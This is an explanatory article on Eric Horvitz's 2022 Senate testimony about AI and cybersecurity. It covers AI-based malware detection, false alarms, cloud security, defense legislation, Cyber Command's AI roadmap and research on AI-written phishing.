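# Eric Horvitz's 2022 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity

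## The hearing, the witnesses and the state of AI in 2022

On 3 May 2022, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity. He urged the US Department of Defense (DoD) and Congress to defend computer networks with AI, prepare for attackers who use it, protect AI systems against tampering, and give people a way to check whether a photograph or video is genuine. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, also testified.

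The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity belongs to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the DoD. According to the committee's stenographic transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), the session ran from 2:43 to 4:05 p.m. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, chaired it, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican. Five of the seven senators on the attendance list asked questions: Manchin, Rounds, Jacky Rosen, Mark Kelly and Marsha Blackburn. A similarly titled hearing on "the state of" AI in DoD operations took place almost a year later, on 19 April 2023, with other witnesses (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2023).

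The hearing arose from the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018 and which issued its final report in March 2021. Before the hearing, Manchin's spokesperson told Politico that it would touch on two of the commission's recommendations, in remarks that the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Policy Insights* reprinted. The first was a framework for defending key AI systems from cyberattack, and the second was new hacking teams at the DoD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to test the security of the government's AI. No Pentagon official was due to testify, so the senators would hear about the DoD's record from two of its suppliers and one outside researcher.

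Manchin argued for the hearing by pointing out that China has four times the population of the United States and that the United States was already short of cybersecurity staff, which he said left automation as "the only option that we have." He also feared that direct DoD investment in AI for cyberspace was lagging. Rounds quoted the NSCAI report's warning that defending against machine-speed adversaries without AI "is an invitation to disaster." Russia had invaded Ukraine less than ten weeks earlier, and Rosen noted that federal officials were telling the country to brace for cyberattacks.

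### The witnesses

Horvitz had worked on AI for several decades, beginning with doctoral research at Stanford on how a program should reason when its time and computing power are limited. He had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society in the field, and in 2022 he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He had also been an NSCAI commissioner, and in his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2022), he said he had chaired the commission's work on trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI, which produced two chapters of its final report. Moore had been a commissioner too, so two of the three witnesses were commenting on recommendations they had helped to write.

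Both men also worked for companies that sell to the DoD. Manchin cited Microsoft's Defender security software as a commercial product that already benefited the department. Moore (2022), in *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, described a project that used Google's software to look for rust in drone photographs of Navy ships. Seven months after the hearing, the DoD chose Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle to share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. These commercial ties do not make the two men's evidence wrong, but they matter most where their advice to the government matches what their employers sell, as when both recommend moving to the cloud.

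Lohn had no such stake, but he also had less access to information. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, Lohn (2022) told the senators that he used no classified sources and had no private corporate data, so there were surely capabilities and incidents he did not know about. He was the most cautious of the three witnesses. His written testimony called some AI techniques for cyber defense the foundations of modern security and others "marketing hype," but he left out the comment about hype when he spoke alongside two vendors.

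### What AI meant, and what it could do

Rounds asked each witness to explain, at "kindergarten or first-grade level," the difference between an ordinary computer program, machine learning, AI and quantum computing. Horvitz began by saying that AI systems are programs like any other, except that their designers want them to emulate aspects of human intelligence: perceiving, reasoning about a situation, deciding well under uncertainty, learning from experience, using language, and generalizing from particular cases. He described machine learning as the sub-area of AI concerned with learning, and said that twenty years of rapid progress in it had ended up "supercharging" other areas such as computer vision and speech recognition.

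That answer did little to distinguish the ordinary program, the first item on Rounds's list, and Lohn explained how it differs from machine learning. People write all of an ordinary program's logic by hand, as a long series of if-then rules, whereas in machine learning the computer works out the rules from many examples. "AI" refers to what software can do, so what counts as AI changes. Lohn's example was accounting software, which was considered AI when preparing a tax return normally took a person, but no longer is. Moore added that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, was AI without machine learning and did not adapt over time.

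Horvitz said that quantum computing is a different thing altogether. A quantum computer uses physical effects that appear at microscopic scales, such as superposition and entanglement, and promises great speed only on certain kinds of problems, such as factoring large numbers. National security agencies are interested because much of today's encryption depends on factoring being hard, so a large working quantum computer could break it.

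Horvitz's written statement described the state of AI confidently and in general terms, without giving benchmark scores or naming systems. He credited many of the previous decade's gains to deep neural networks, a form of machine learning in which many layers of simple computing units adjust their connections as they process examples. He wrote that, given enough data and computing power, these networks had passed human baselines on some vision and language benchmarks at a rate that "has surprised even seasoned experts."

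In his spoken answers, Horvitz mentioned AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, programs that predict the structure of proteins, and Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant then in private preview. Lohn wrote that AI-generated text had become nearly as convincing as text written by people. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost seven months after the hearing.

The witnesses differed on the prospects for larger models. Horvitz said that models were getting bigger and that the benefits of size showed no "leveling off just yet." Late in the hearing he noted that the largest ones took a great deal of specialized hardware and energy, and Lohn replied that this trajectory was "starting to look less promising because it requires so much." Lohn was right about the expense, but progress continued. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the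 code at the leading laboratories. AI systems have also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and found new weaknesses in cryptography.

### Two versions of the testimony

Horvitz gave his definitions first because he thought Rounds wanted a quick round of answers before the opening statements. Lohn and Moore went on to their prepared remarks, and Horvitz had to ask politely for his turn. His opening statement was much shorter than the document he had submitted, which appeared on Microsoft's website the same day under the title *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions* (2022).

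The written statement has four areas: AI for cyber defense, AI-powered attacks, attacks on AI systems, and AI in "malign information operations," meaning organized deception with fabricated media. Each ends in a list of recommendations, 21 in all. The spoken statement has the first three areas and five recommendations:

1. Invest in research on AI for defense and on the attacks to come, including red-teaming, which means playing the attacker in order to find weaknesses first.
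2. Create incentives for partnerships across sectors that share data, experience, best practices and research.
3. Design AI systems with an understanding of adversarial AI, the techniques for attacking such systems through their inputs, training data or models.
4. Train cybersecurity and AI staff in the particular vulnerabilities of AI systems.
5. Develop AI systems at the DoD and other federal agencies securely throughout their life cycle, protecting both data and programs.

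Horvitz left information operations out of his spoken recommendations and discussed deepfakes only when Blackburn asked about malign influence campaigns. The shorter spoken list also omitted most of the requests that were specific enough for Congress or the DoD to mark as completed. In writing, Horvitz had asked for passage of the Deepfake Task Force Act, mandatory security reviews of AI engineering projects at the DoD, and the research money that the NSCAI had proposed for DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. The five spoken points give only general directions, with no sums, deadlines or responsible offices.

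### Ahead of China, and a D at home

Manchin asked whether the United States was behind, "in the hunt" or on the cutting edge. All three witnesses said it was ahead. "We are ahead. We are losing ground," said Moore, whose main worry was organizational structure. Lohn, who had studied the question directly, thought the United States led in innovation but China was gaining. He thought the DoD could even get ahead of industry in one respect, because the military always has an adversary, while commercial developers often build products that no natural adversary is trying to subvert.

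Horvitz said the United States led in core principles and creative applications, but technical advances now "spread around the world like lightning," so scientists everywhere kept pace with one another. He said computing power was much scarcer than technical knowledge. He guessed that two places in the United States and a couple in China could train models at the largest scale, and he was concerned that academic researchers could not. He also worried about how the DoD would fit scientific results into the daily work of its staff.

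None of the three offered a measurement, and "ahead" meant something different in each answer. The same subcommittee heard a more detailed comparison in March 2025, at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*. According to the summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), the United States still led in computing capacity, China had pulled ahead in data, and the two were level in algorithms. That fits Horvitz's account fairly well, because he had called computing resources scarce and had said that knowledge of algorithms would spread.

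Rounds then asked what grade the DoD deserved for its use of AI. Horvitz replied that he would give "most of this country a D, maybe a C minus, given the potential." He was grading the country against what AI could do, a harsh standard, and the grade is easy to misquote as a verdict on the Pentagon. The Washington Times (2022) opened its report with his warning that the country was falling short. Horvitz's first example was health care, which he called a sleeping giant for AI. He said he did not want to call the DoD a failure, since it was doing some of the most energetic catching up of any organization, and he pointed to logistics, planning and personnel as areas where even basic machine learning would help.

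Lohn declined to give a letter grade but would not go as low as a D, partly because the DoD has to field AI in the face of opponents who want it to fail. Moore also gave no grade and feared "just lots of talk." He put his hopes in the DoD's new chief digital and AI officer, but said the government had to back whoever held the post because "you cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems."

The office was to absorb the department's Joint AI Center and report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, according to the trade publication C4ISRNET. Its first head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and told a reporter that he did not yet know "what levers to pull," according to Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon's AI efforts* (2022). The DoD requested about $384 million for AI work aligned with his office for fiscal year 2023. Martell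 stayed about two years. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by March 2024 he was telling a House panel that AI was "neither a panacea nor is it a Pandora's box," and that claims about it should be judged one use at a time.

### Staff and allies

Every senator who raised the cybersecurity workforce described a shortage of workers. In his written testimony, Horvitz cited a worldwide shortage of 2.72 million cybersecurity professionals, from a 2021 survey by the professional body (ISC)², and a US government forecast that jobs in the field would grow by 33 percent between 2020 and 2030. Rosen said the United States had 600,000 open cybersecurity jobs, more than 3,500 of them in her state, Nevada.

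Rounds cited a newspaper article's claim that most AI engineers working in the United States came from China and had studied there. None of the witnesses addressed the claim. Horvitz said he was proud that the country was still "the world's talent magnet," then called for more training at home through more investment in community colleges, more courses for people already in work, and free online classes like those Microsoft had opened on LinkedIn. Those classes had drawn nearly three million "engagements," but he did not say how many people had finished a course or found a job. Moore advised community college students to learn the programming language Python, take a data science class, and let an employer teach them the rest. Lohn wanted the armed forces to train enlisted personnel as well as officers, who could take the skills with them when they left.

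Moore also thought the DoD needed to employ such people directly. He feared that the government would respond to a new attack by opening a procurement process to find a contractor. At Google, he wrote, a newly discovered threat had to be patched well within 24 hours and permanently fixed within two weeks.

Manchin had presented automation as the way for the United States to avoid a manpower contest it could not win. Neither company witness thought automation would shrink the workforce. Horvitz expected people to move to more creative and intensive work, and thought there would be plenty of it. Moore imagined one person doing work that took 10,000 people in 2022, but thought "quite an army of humans" would still be needed. His written statement described a smaller gain, with 5,000 people doing the work of 50,000. The large difference between a tenfold and a ten-thousandfold gain suggests that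 he meant neither number literally.

Cooperation with allies came up in only one exchange, when Rosen, a sponsor of a bill for a joint US-Israeli AI center, asked Horvitz how to work with international partners. He referred to the NSCAI's proposals for sharing technology and data among allies and like-minded nations, for operations as well as research. He then argued that the United States could lead by example. AI systems can be biased, hard to explain or a danger to civil liberties, he said, and other democracies would want to see how to deploy them in keeping with human rights and the rule of law. He did not name any partner countries or mechanisms for cooperation.

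### How far to trust the transcript

A second international question, raised later, was whether the world needs a "digital Geneva Convention" to protect hospitals, pipelines and power systems from cyberattack. The transcript attributes it to Manchin, almost certainly by mistake, and the speaker was very probably Horvitz. Manchin had just asked the witnesses why nobody could stop such attacks, and Moore had answered. The next speaker says that "colleagues" have discussed new international laws for four or five years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had proposed a convention under that name in February 2017. Lohn then begins, "I will add on just a little bit," which suggests he was following another witness.

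The transcript also credits Lohn with the first reply to Rounds's question about the current threat from AI-enabled attacks, but the speaker was probably Horvitz. The phrase "scarce evidence" echoes Horvitz's prepared remarks, and after Moore's turn Rounds calls on "Dr. Lohn?" as though he had not yet spoken. This attribution is somewhat less certain than the previous one because part of the reply suits Lohn, who had talked about China's hacking competitions in his opening statement.

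Smaller slips are common. Horvitz appears to praise AlphaFold for advancing the understanding "of sale of machinery," where he must have meant the machinery of cells. The video of the hearing can show who was speaking. The official printed version is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial intelligence applications to operations in cyberspace* (2025), S. Hrg. 117-958, and anyone quoting either passage under a speaker's name should check it there first.

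## Using AI to detect and stop attacks

Rounds asked the witnesses how their companies were using AI to defend themselves. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Horvitz describes a cycle in which sensors on computers across many organizations send in records of activity. Machine learning turns these records into models that predict attacks and filters that block them. Human specialists work alongside the models, and the company quickly sends updates to the machines it protects. Horvitz said he would love to see more of this at the DoD and other federal agencies.

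The cycle depends on data from many attacks. A single organization sees few, but a supplier that monitors millions of machines can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Moore thought the DoD was at a disadvantage because its data sat in separate silos, and he told the senators that "AI without data these days is pretty worthless."

### The stages of defense

In his written statement, Horvitz listed six stages of security work that already used AI and said he would discuss each, but he covered four: prevention, detection, investigation and repair, and threat intelligence.

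Prevention means stopping a malicious file or message before it does harm. Traditionally, security software reduces each file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and checks it against a blocklist of known malware hashes. Changing a single character in a file completely changes an ordinary hash, so an attacker can easily get past the list. Fuzzy hashing gives similar files similar fingerprints, and a machine learning model can then judge whether a new file closely resembles known malware. Horvitz thought this ability to generalize was essential, citing the AV-Test Institute, a testing body, which counted more than 125 million new malware threats in 2021.

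Horvitz's example was GoldMax, malware that stays on a network disguised as a routine scheduled task. It belonged to the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds operation, which had compromised thousands of networks through one supplier's software. In 2021, Microsoft's Defender used fuzzy hashing and an AI pattern recognizer to block a previously unseen file that turned out to be a new variant of GoldMax. This is good evidence that the method can recognize variants of known malware, but weaker evidence for Horvitz's claim that AI can detect "attacks never seen before," because GoldMax was already known.

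Horvitz described neural networks that detect attacks already under way by combining many weak signals from inside a computer, such as programs starting and stopping, files being renamed, and odd network traffic. Other algorithms estimate the probability of "lateral movement," in which malware spreads from machine to machine. Plenty of legitimate work, such as an administrator logging in to fifty computers, looks like lateral movement, so simple rules raise many false alarms. When a sequence of alerts matches known ransomware, the system can automatically cut a device off from the network. Horvitz compared this to a bank declining a suspicious card payment.

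In his main example, from March 2022, a Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft called Iridium and others call Sandworm planted wiper malware, which erases data and programs, at a shipping company in Lviv, Ukraine. The wiper was first documented on a machine running Defender with cloud protection switched on, and Horvitz wrote that Defender's machine learning models blocked it on that first encounter. When Rosen asked him to explain how pattern recognition finds malware, he told this story instead of describing the mechanism. He added that the wiper was related to known malware, as in the GoldMax case, and that Microsoft had immediately sent a patch and alerts to Ukraine. Kelly guessed that people, rather than AI, had handled the patch and alerts.

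The Lviv block was a wartime success, but Microsoft could document it because its own software was on the target's machine. A wiper that first struck an unprotected computer would not have become an example in the testimony. Both of Horvitz's cases also involve outsiders bringing in malicious software. Moore pointed to the different problem of insiders who already have legitimate access, whom the system has to detect by looking for strange patterns in their behavior.

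Investigating and repairing a breach requires knowing which devices and data the attacker reached, how the attack spread and who was responsible, and gathering the records is tedious. Horvitz described AI's use here only as a promising and open area of research. On threat intelligence, the study of attackers, he reported that Microsoft was tracking more than 40 state-backed groups and 140 other threat groups across 20 countries. AI helped tag names and other details in incoming reports and showed promise in linking separate campaigns to the same attacker.

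### What Microsoft's totals can show

According to Horvitz, Microsoft's Defender suite, "supported by AI techniques," blocked more than 9.6 billion malware threats in 2021, along with 35.7 billion phishing and other malicious emails and 25.6 billion attempts to hijack accounts. The malware blocks alone averaged about 300 a second, which is too many for any human staff to review one by one, so the work has to be automated.

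These figures are weak evidence of how well the automation works. Horvitz didn't say how many attacks got through or how many harmless files Defender blocked by mistake. He also didn't separate what AI caught from what an ordinary blocklist would have caught. The total is about 77 times AV-Test's count of new malware for the same year, which suggests that it counts the same programs each time they turn up on a different machine, and it would rise if attackers sent more copies.

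A detector's past performance is an uncertain guide to its future performance. Lohn told the senators that as an AI learns attackers' tactics, the attackers adapt to evade it. A detector that caught nearly every attack last year may therefore do worse this year, even if its software hasn't changed.

### False alarms

Manchin complained in his opening statement that security products raised so many false alarms that analysts could not investigate every alert and missed real intrusions the software had flagged. Horvitz cited a 2021 survey by Trend Micro, another security vendor, in which 51 percent of the people running security operations said the volume of alerts overwhelmed their teams. They estimated that 27 percent of their time was lost to false positives.

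An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic behind the complaint. A large network records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious ones. An analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm and works an eight-hour shift. The table shows the results for one day at three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed per day |
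|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% | about 210 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% | about 23 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% | about 4 |

Harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily that even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent leaves analysts with about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Cutting that rate would help far more than catching the last attack in every hundred. Manchin predicted that AI would catch more intrusions and raise fewer false alarms. A better detector can do both, whereas making an existing one more sensitive catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

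Horvitz told Kelly that false positives were one of the problems with automation. He expected more training data to reduce both false positives and false negatives over time. In the meantime, an organization could choose to accept frustrating shutdowns where it most needed protection, an approach he called "context-sensitive control of thresholds on automation."

He gave no formula, but a standard rule from decision theory captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is under attack, *C* the cost of shutting it down needlessly, and *M* the cost of missing an attack. Leaving the machine connected costs *pM* on average, and isolating it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Isolation is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

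*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that needlessly disconnecting an office laptop costs $200 and missing an attack on it costs $100,000. The software should then disconnect the laptop whenever the probability of attack exceeds 0.2 percent. For a server that runs a whole organization's logistics, a needless disconnection might cost $500,000 and a missed attack $2 million, which raises the threshold to 20 percent. An alarm from the worst detector in the table means roughly a 1 percent chance of attack, so the software should disconnect the laptop but leave the server to a human analyst. An alarm from the best detector means about a 50 percent chance, so the software should disconnect both.

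Horvitz's bank comparison works because declining a genuine card payment does little harm. In a military operation, disconnecting a command system by mistake could do as much damage as the attack, and an enemy who knew the threshold was low could set off alarms on purpose. Using the rule also requires an accurate estimate of *p*, which is hard to get when real attacks are rare and attackers keep changing their methods.

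### Is the cloud safer?

Blackburn asked what Microsoft had learned from Hafnium, its name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into customers' email servers in early 2021. Those customers ran Microsoft's Exchange software on their own premises. Horvitz said the main lesson was that "on-prem is not as secure as cloud," meaning that customers who run their own servers are at more risk than those who use a supplier's servers over the internet. He said that old software needs constant updates and that many small and medium-sized businesses have no IT team. He advised moving to the cloud and letting the big technology companies do the work.

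Moore had already urged the DoD to build on a secure cloud, "not on my cloud, necessarily." Moore's and Horvitz's employers both sell cloud services, and Horvitz did not mention in his answer that the software Hafnium exploited was Microsoft's own. Lohn, whose employer does not sell cloud services, agreed that old systems are hard to patch. He proposed more protection around those systems and higher security standards for the companies that run them.

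Events since then have supported both sides. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code used to confirm users' identities, and used it to forge logins to the company's cloud email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the hackers had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key. Customers could not have stopped the intrusion by patching their own machines.

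The attacks of July 2025 fit Horvitz's advice much better. Hackers compromised hundreds of organizations by exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. The flaws did not affect the cloud version. But customers' habits were only part of the problem, because Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed the flaws, and some intruders stole keys that could let them back in even after a complete fix.

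Moving to the cloud spares customers much of the patching, but it also makes them depend on how well one supplier protects its keys. Horvitz's advice still looks sound for a small business without an IT team. His general claim is less convincing for the DoD, which has its own specialists and more to lose from a failure that exposes many agencies at once.

Congress backed the move with some conditions. In its report on the Senate's version of the yearly defense bill, *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly supported the DoD's purchase of Microsoft's Office 365 cloud services. It also told congressional auditors to examine whether the fees cloud companies charge for moving data out could lock the department in to one supplier. The final act required a plan for testing the security of commercial clouds, according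 to the committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### Five recommendations and what Congress did

Horvitz ended the defensive part of his written statement with five recommendations:

1. Follow basic good practice, such as requiring more than a password to log in, testing backups, installing patches, rehearsing the response to an incident, and keeping networks off the internet if they do not need it.
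2. Invest in cybersecurity education and training, covering AI systems as well as traditional ones.
3. Fund research on using machine learning, reasoning and automation against every step of an attack.
4. Create incentives for sharing data and research across sectors, as in his spoken list.
5. Develop benchmarks and public rankings specific to cybersecurity, to validate research.

The first doesn't require AI, and would probably help many organizations more than the other four. The fifth would help provide a common test of how many attacks a product misses and how many false alarms it raises, which Microsoft's totals lack.

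Congress acted on parts of the list in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which became law on 23 December 2022. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists a scholarship program for students who agree to work for the DoD in cyber and digital jobs, and a further $20 million for a National Security Agency training pilot. The act also authorized an extra $75 million for DARPA to carry out NSCAI recommendations. Rosen had said at the hearing that the commission wanted $20 million more for DARPA's work on AI-enabled cyber defense, but the $75 million was not for cyber defense alone. The act authorized another $50 million for AI at US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. An authorization permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money in a separate law.

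The act also told the DoD to set up collections of its data that companies and other organizations could use to develop AI, the trade publication DefenseScoop reported. This partly meets Horvitz's fourth request. There was less progress on benchmarks. The Senate bill required the DoD's test director to make a determination about commercial security products before they ran on the department's networks, though officials could waive this requirement. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's March 2025 hearing, David Ferris of the AI company Cohere was still asking Congress to support testing designed for particular defense uses. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which sells such tests, added that AI models often score well on public benchmarks because they have already been exposed to them.

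### Section 1554

The provision closest to Horvitz's testimony, U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), gave Cyber Command and the DoD's chief information officer 270 days to write a five-year plan for adopting AI in cyber operations. The plan had to include a schedule, costs, gaps in skills, and an assessment of the threat from adversaries' AI. It also had to measure AI adoption for each activity, which would show how widely the DoD uses AI but not whether AI catches more attacks.

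The section lists four areas for the plan to cover, and three of them match headings in Horvitz's written statement.

| Horvitz's heading | Corresponding item in section 1554 |
|---|---|
| Advancing cybersecurity with AI | Advancing the security of DoD systems with AI |
| Uses of AI to power cyberattacks | Defending against adversaries' AI-based attacks |
| Vulnerabilities of AI systems to attacks | Assessing and reducing the vulnerabilities of AI systems used in cyber operations |
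| Uses of AI in malign information operations | None |
| None | Using AI in "cyber effects operations," which include US attacks on adversaries' systems |

The hearing may have influenced the provision. The resemblance is close, and the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose members included Manchin and Rounds, issued its report on the bill eleven weeks after the hearing. But in explaining the provision, the report credited the NSCAI's "strong emphasis" on AI in cyberspace and did not mention the hearing. The committee was worried that Cyber Command was slow to adopt AI and that a DoD program to speed up AI at the military commands included nothing for Cyber Command. The passage recommending the extra $50 million does not mention the hearing either.

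The evidence does not show that Horvitz's testimony shaped section 1554. Horvitz had been an NSCAI commissioner, so his testimony and the law could resemble each other because both drew on the commission's work. The idea also predates both. Gregory Allen, a former DoD official, told DefenseScoop that in 2016 the head of Cyber Command had called AI foundational to cybersecurity. Allen summed up the new provision as Congress saying, "Tell me how you're going to make it happen."

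### Cyber Command's plan

The plan was due in September 2023, followed by a classified briefing to Congress. By April 2024, General Timothy Haugh, then head of Cyber Command, had said that the command had developed its roadmap and was already using AI in operations. According to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*, he had set up a task force to move from "opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption." Its three jobs were to deliver AI for operations, settle the policies and standards needed for adoption, and counter AI threats.

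That September, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024) publicly outlined more than 100 activities. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the command would start with over 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. According to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*, the task force joined the Cyber National Mission Force, an elite unit within the command, and tested large language models and other AI tools in 90-day cycles.

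Funding came slowly. For fiscal year 2026, Cyber Command proposed a $5 million AI project within a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. DefenseScoop reported that the command had moved the money from its operations and maintenance budget. The project, which is only part of the command's AI work, was meant to set data standards and label data so that AI systems could use them. Moore had called this groundwork essential in 2022. At the 2025 hearing, Tadross said that the DoD was still erasing or shelving the data from its exercises. Cyber Command, DARPA and the DoD's AI office had given the senators their own account in a closed session before the hearing.

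By 2026 the plan was part of a wider push. The DoD had issued an AI Acceleration Strategy in January, and Army Cyber Command was building AI into its daily work, according to DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, an official military account. U.S. Cyber Command wrote in its summary of a reform called CYBERCOM 2.0 that its old way of building its forces had hindered the quick adoption of AI. A bill introduced in the Senate called for another roadmap from the command, with a first briefing due by 1 November 2026 (U.S. Congress).

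None of these public accounts gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the DoD's networks, but they do show that the armed forces were treating automation cautiously. In the second half of 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, disclosed a new task force that was exploring uses of AI ranging from office work to agents "hunting" for intruders on the DoD's networks. He told DefenseScoop that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks by themselves. This approach would still allow the automatic shutdowns Horvitz described if a human commander set the threshold and took responsibility for mistakes.

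## Preparing for attacks carried out with AI

Horvitz's advice on defense drew on products that Microsoft already sold, but he had much less evidence about the use of AI to plan, carry out or scale cyberattacks. In his written statement, he conceded that there was "scarce information to date on the active use of AI in cyberattacks." Hackers had stolen data about Americans, interfered in elections and spread propaganda without any sophisticated AI. His warning therefore rested on researchers' demonstrations and on his forecast that AI would help attackers reach more targets, work faster and succeed more often. He expected sophisticated groups to adopt it first and others to soon buy or borrow their tools.

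Horvitz made a bolder claim in his closing summary, where he said that state and non-state actors "are beginning to leverage AI in numerous ways." But in his chapter on cyberattacks, he reported only one use of modern AI by real attackers. Microsoft had tracked groups that used it to make convincing fake social media profiles as lures.

Rounds asked how serious the threat then was to the DoD's networks and to American businesses. The first reply, probably from Horvitz, was again that evidence was scarce. Lohn suggested in his written testimony that this was because ordinary scripts already did most of an attacker's work, so a person only had to manage them. He thought attackers who had too many victims to handle, or who could not easily communicate with a target, would want software that made its own decisions.

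In his opening statement, Manchin said the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation had more victims than they could exploit by hand. He feared that AI could let Russia or China exploit every network they got into.

### Horvitz's kinds of offensive AI

| Kind | What the attacker gains | Horvitz's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic automation | Malware that adapts to its surroundings | Real malware that appeared to check time zones and keep to local working hours |
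| Voice imitation | A way past systems that recognize a person's voice | A demonstration at the 2018 DEF CON hacker conference |
| Personalized phishing | More people fooled by fraudulent messages | Two studies, from 2018 and 2021 |
| Password guessing | Correct guesses in fewer attempts | Academic research |
| Evasion of detection | Malware and network traffic that look harmless | Academic research, and decoy traffic generated for a 2016 contest |

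Of the examples, only the automation came from real attacks, and Horvitz called it rudimentary because it merely encoded an attacker's knowledge as rules. The others show what was technically possible, but not that criminals would find AI cheaper or more reliable than the methods they already had.

### The two phishing studies

Phishing messages trick people into revealing information or opening a malicious link. According to a figure Lohn cited, 36 percent of intrusions involved phishing. Attackers traditionally had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and spending time tailoring a message to one person, a technique called spear phishing. Horvitz cited two studies as evidence that AI could do the tailoring.

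*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) describes a program that selected Twitter users who looked valuable or easy to engage. A neural network then wrote each user a short post on a topic from their timeline, and the program sent it at the hour when they were usually active. Each post included a link that led harmlessly to Google's home page. Of 90 posts, between 30 and 66 percent drew a click. The range is wide because automated crawlers also open links, and the researchers could not always tell them from people.

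They compared this result with rates of 5 to 14 percent for large phishing campaigns. But their program had picked promising targets on a platform where people expect short, sloppy messages, so the comparison can't show how much the AI's writing contributed.

A second test compared the program with one person over two hours. The program reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. On those figures, the program got more than five times as many clicks, but its rate per message was slightly lower, at 34 percent against 38. Horvitz wrote that the study showed how AI could "significantly raise the probability" of a click. The study's only direct comparison with a human supports a different claim, that AI lets an attacker reach many more people with only a small drop in the click rate. The comparison is rough because the person used pre-written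 messages and the program ran without its timing feature.

In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and two colleagues (2021) at Singapore's Government Technology Agency fed people's public profiles into a commercial service that analyzes personality. They gave its advice to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which wrote the spear-phishing emails. They compared this process with their usual manual one in three authorized exercises. Each method targeted 25 people in the first exercise, 117 in the second and 10 in the third. The AI method clearly won two exercises and narrowly lost the other, according to SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*.

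The researchers then sent personalized AI emails to people whom the first round had identified as susceptible. They didn't repeat the manual method because it had done so poorly, so there were no human-written emails to compare with the personalized ones. One of the researchers told the audience that the click rate reached 60 percent in the first exercise, but that group had only five people, so three people clicked. People also had to select and edit the AI's drafts, one of which set a deadline that had already passed. The study therefore compared people using AI with people working without it.

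Horvitz reported that the AI-generated messages did better "by a significant margin" and mentioned none of these limits. He cited a Wired article instead of the researchers' slides. The same phrase appears in a press account quoted in *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, a post on OpenAI's user forum.

Later research gives his forecast better support. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails on 112 people. Generic emails drew clicks from 19 to 28 percent of recipients, and GPT-written ones from 30 to 44 percent. Emails that people designed with a set of persuasion rules called the V-Triad still did much better, at 69 to 79 percent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that ten Instagram posts per person were enough for commercial and open-source models to write highly personalized emails.

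### Code at the push of a button

Kelly asked how long it would be before someone could give an AI a set of requirements, "hit a button" and get powerful attack code. Horvitz answered by discussing Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. He said the language model behind it could generate code for both cyber offense and cyber defense, and that Microsoft had studied the system before its general release to make it safer. He gave no date for Kelly's scenario but called automated code-writing "surprisingly real these days." He left open how companies should offer such tools to the public.

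At the subcommittee's March 2025 hearing, which the Senate Armed Services Committee published, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND raised a larger version of Kelly's question. He asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers "at the touch of a button."

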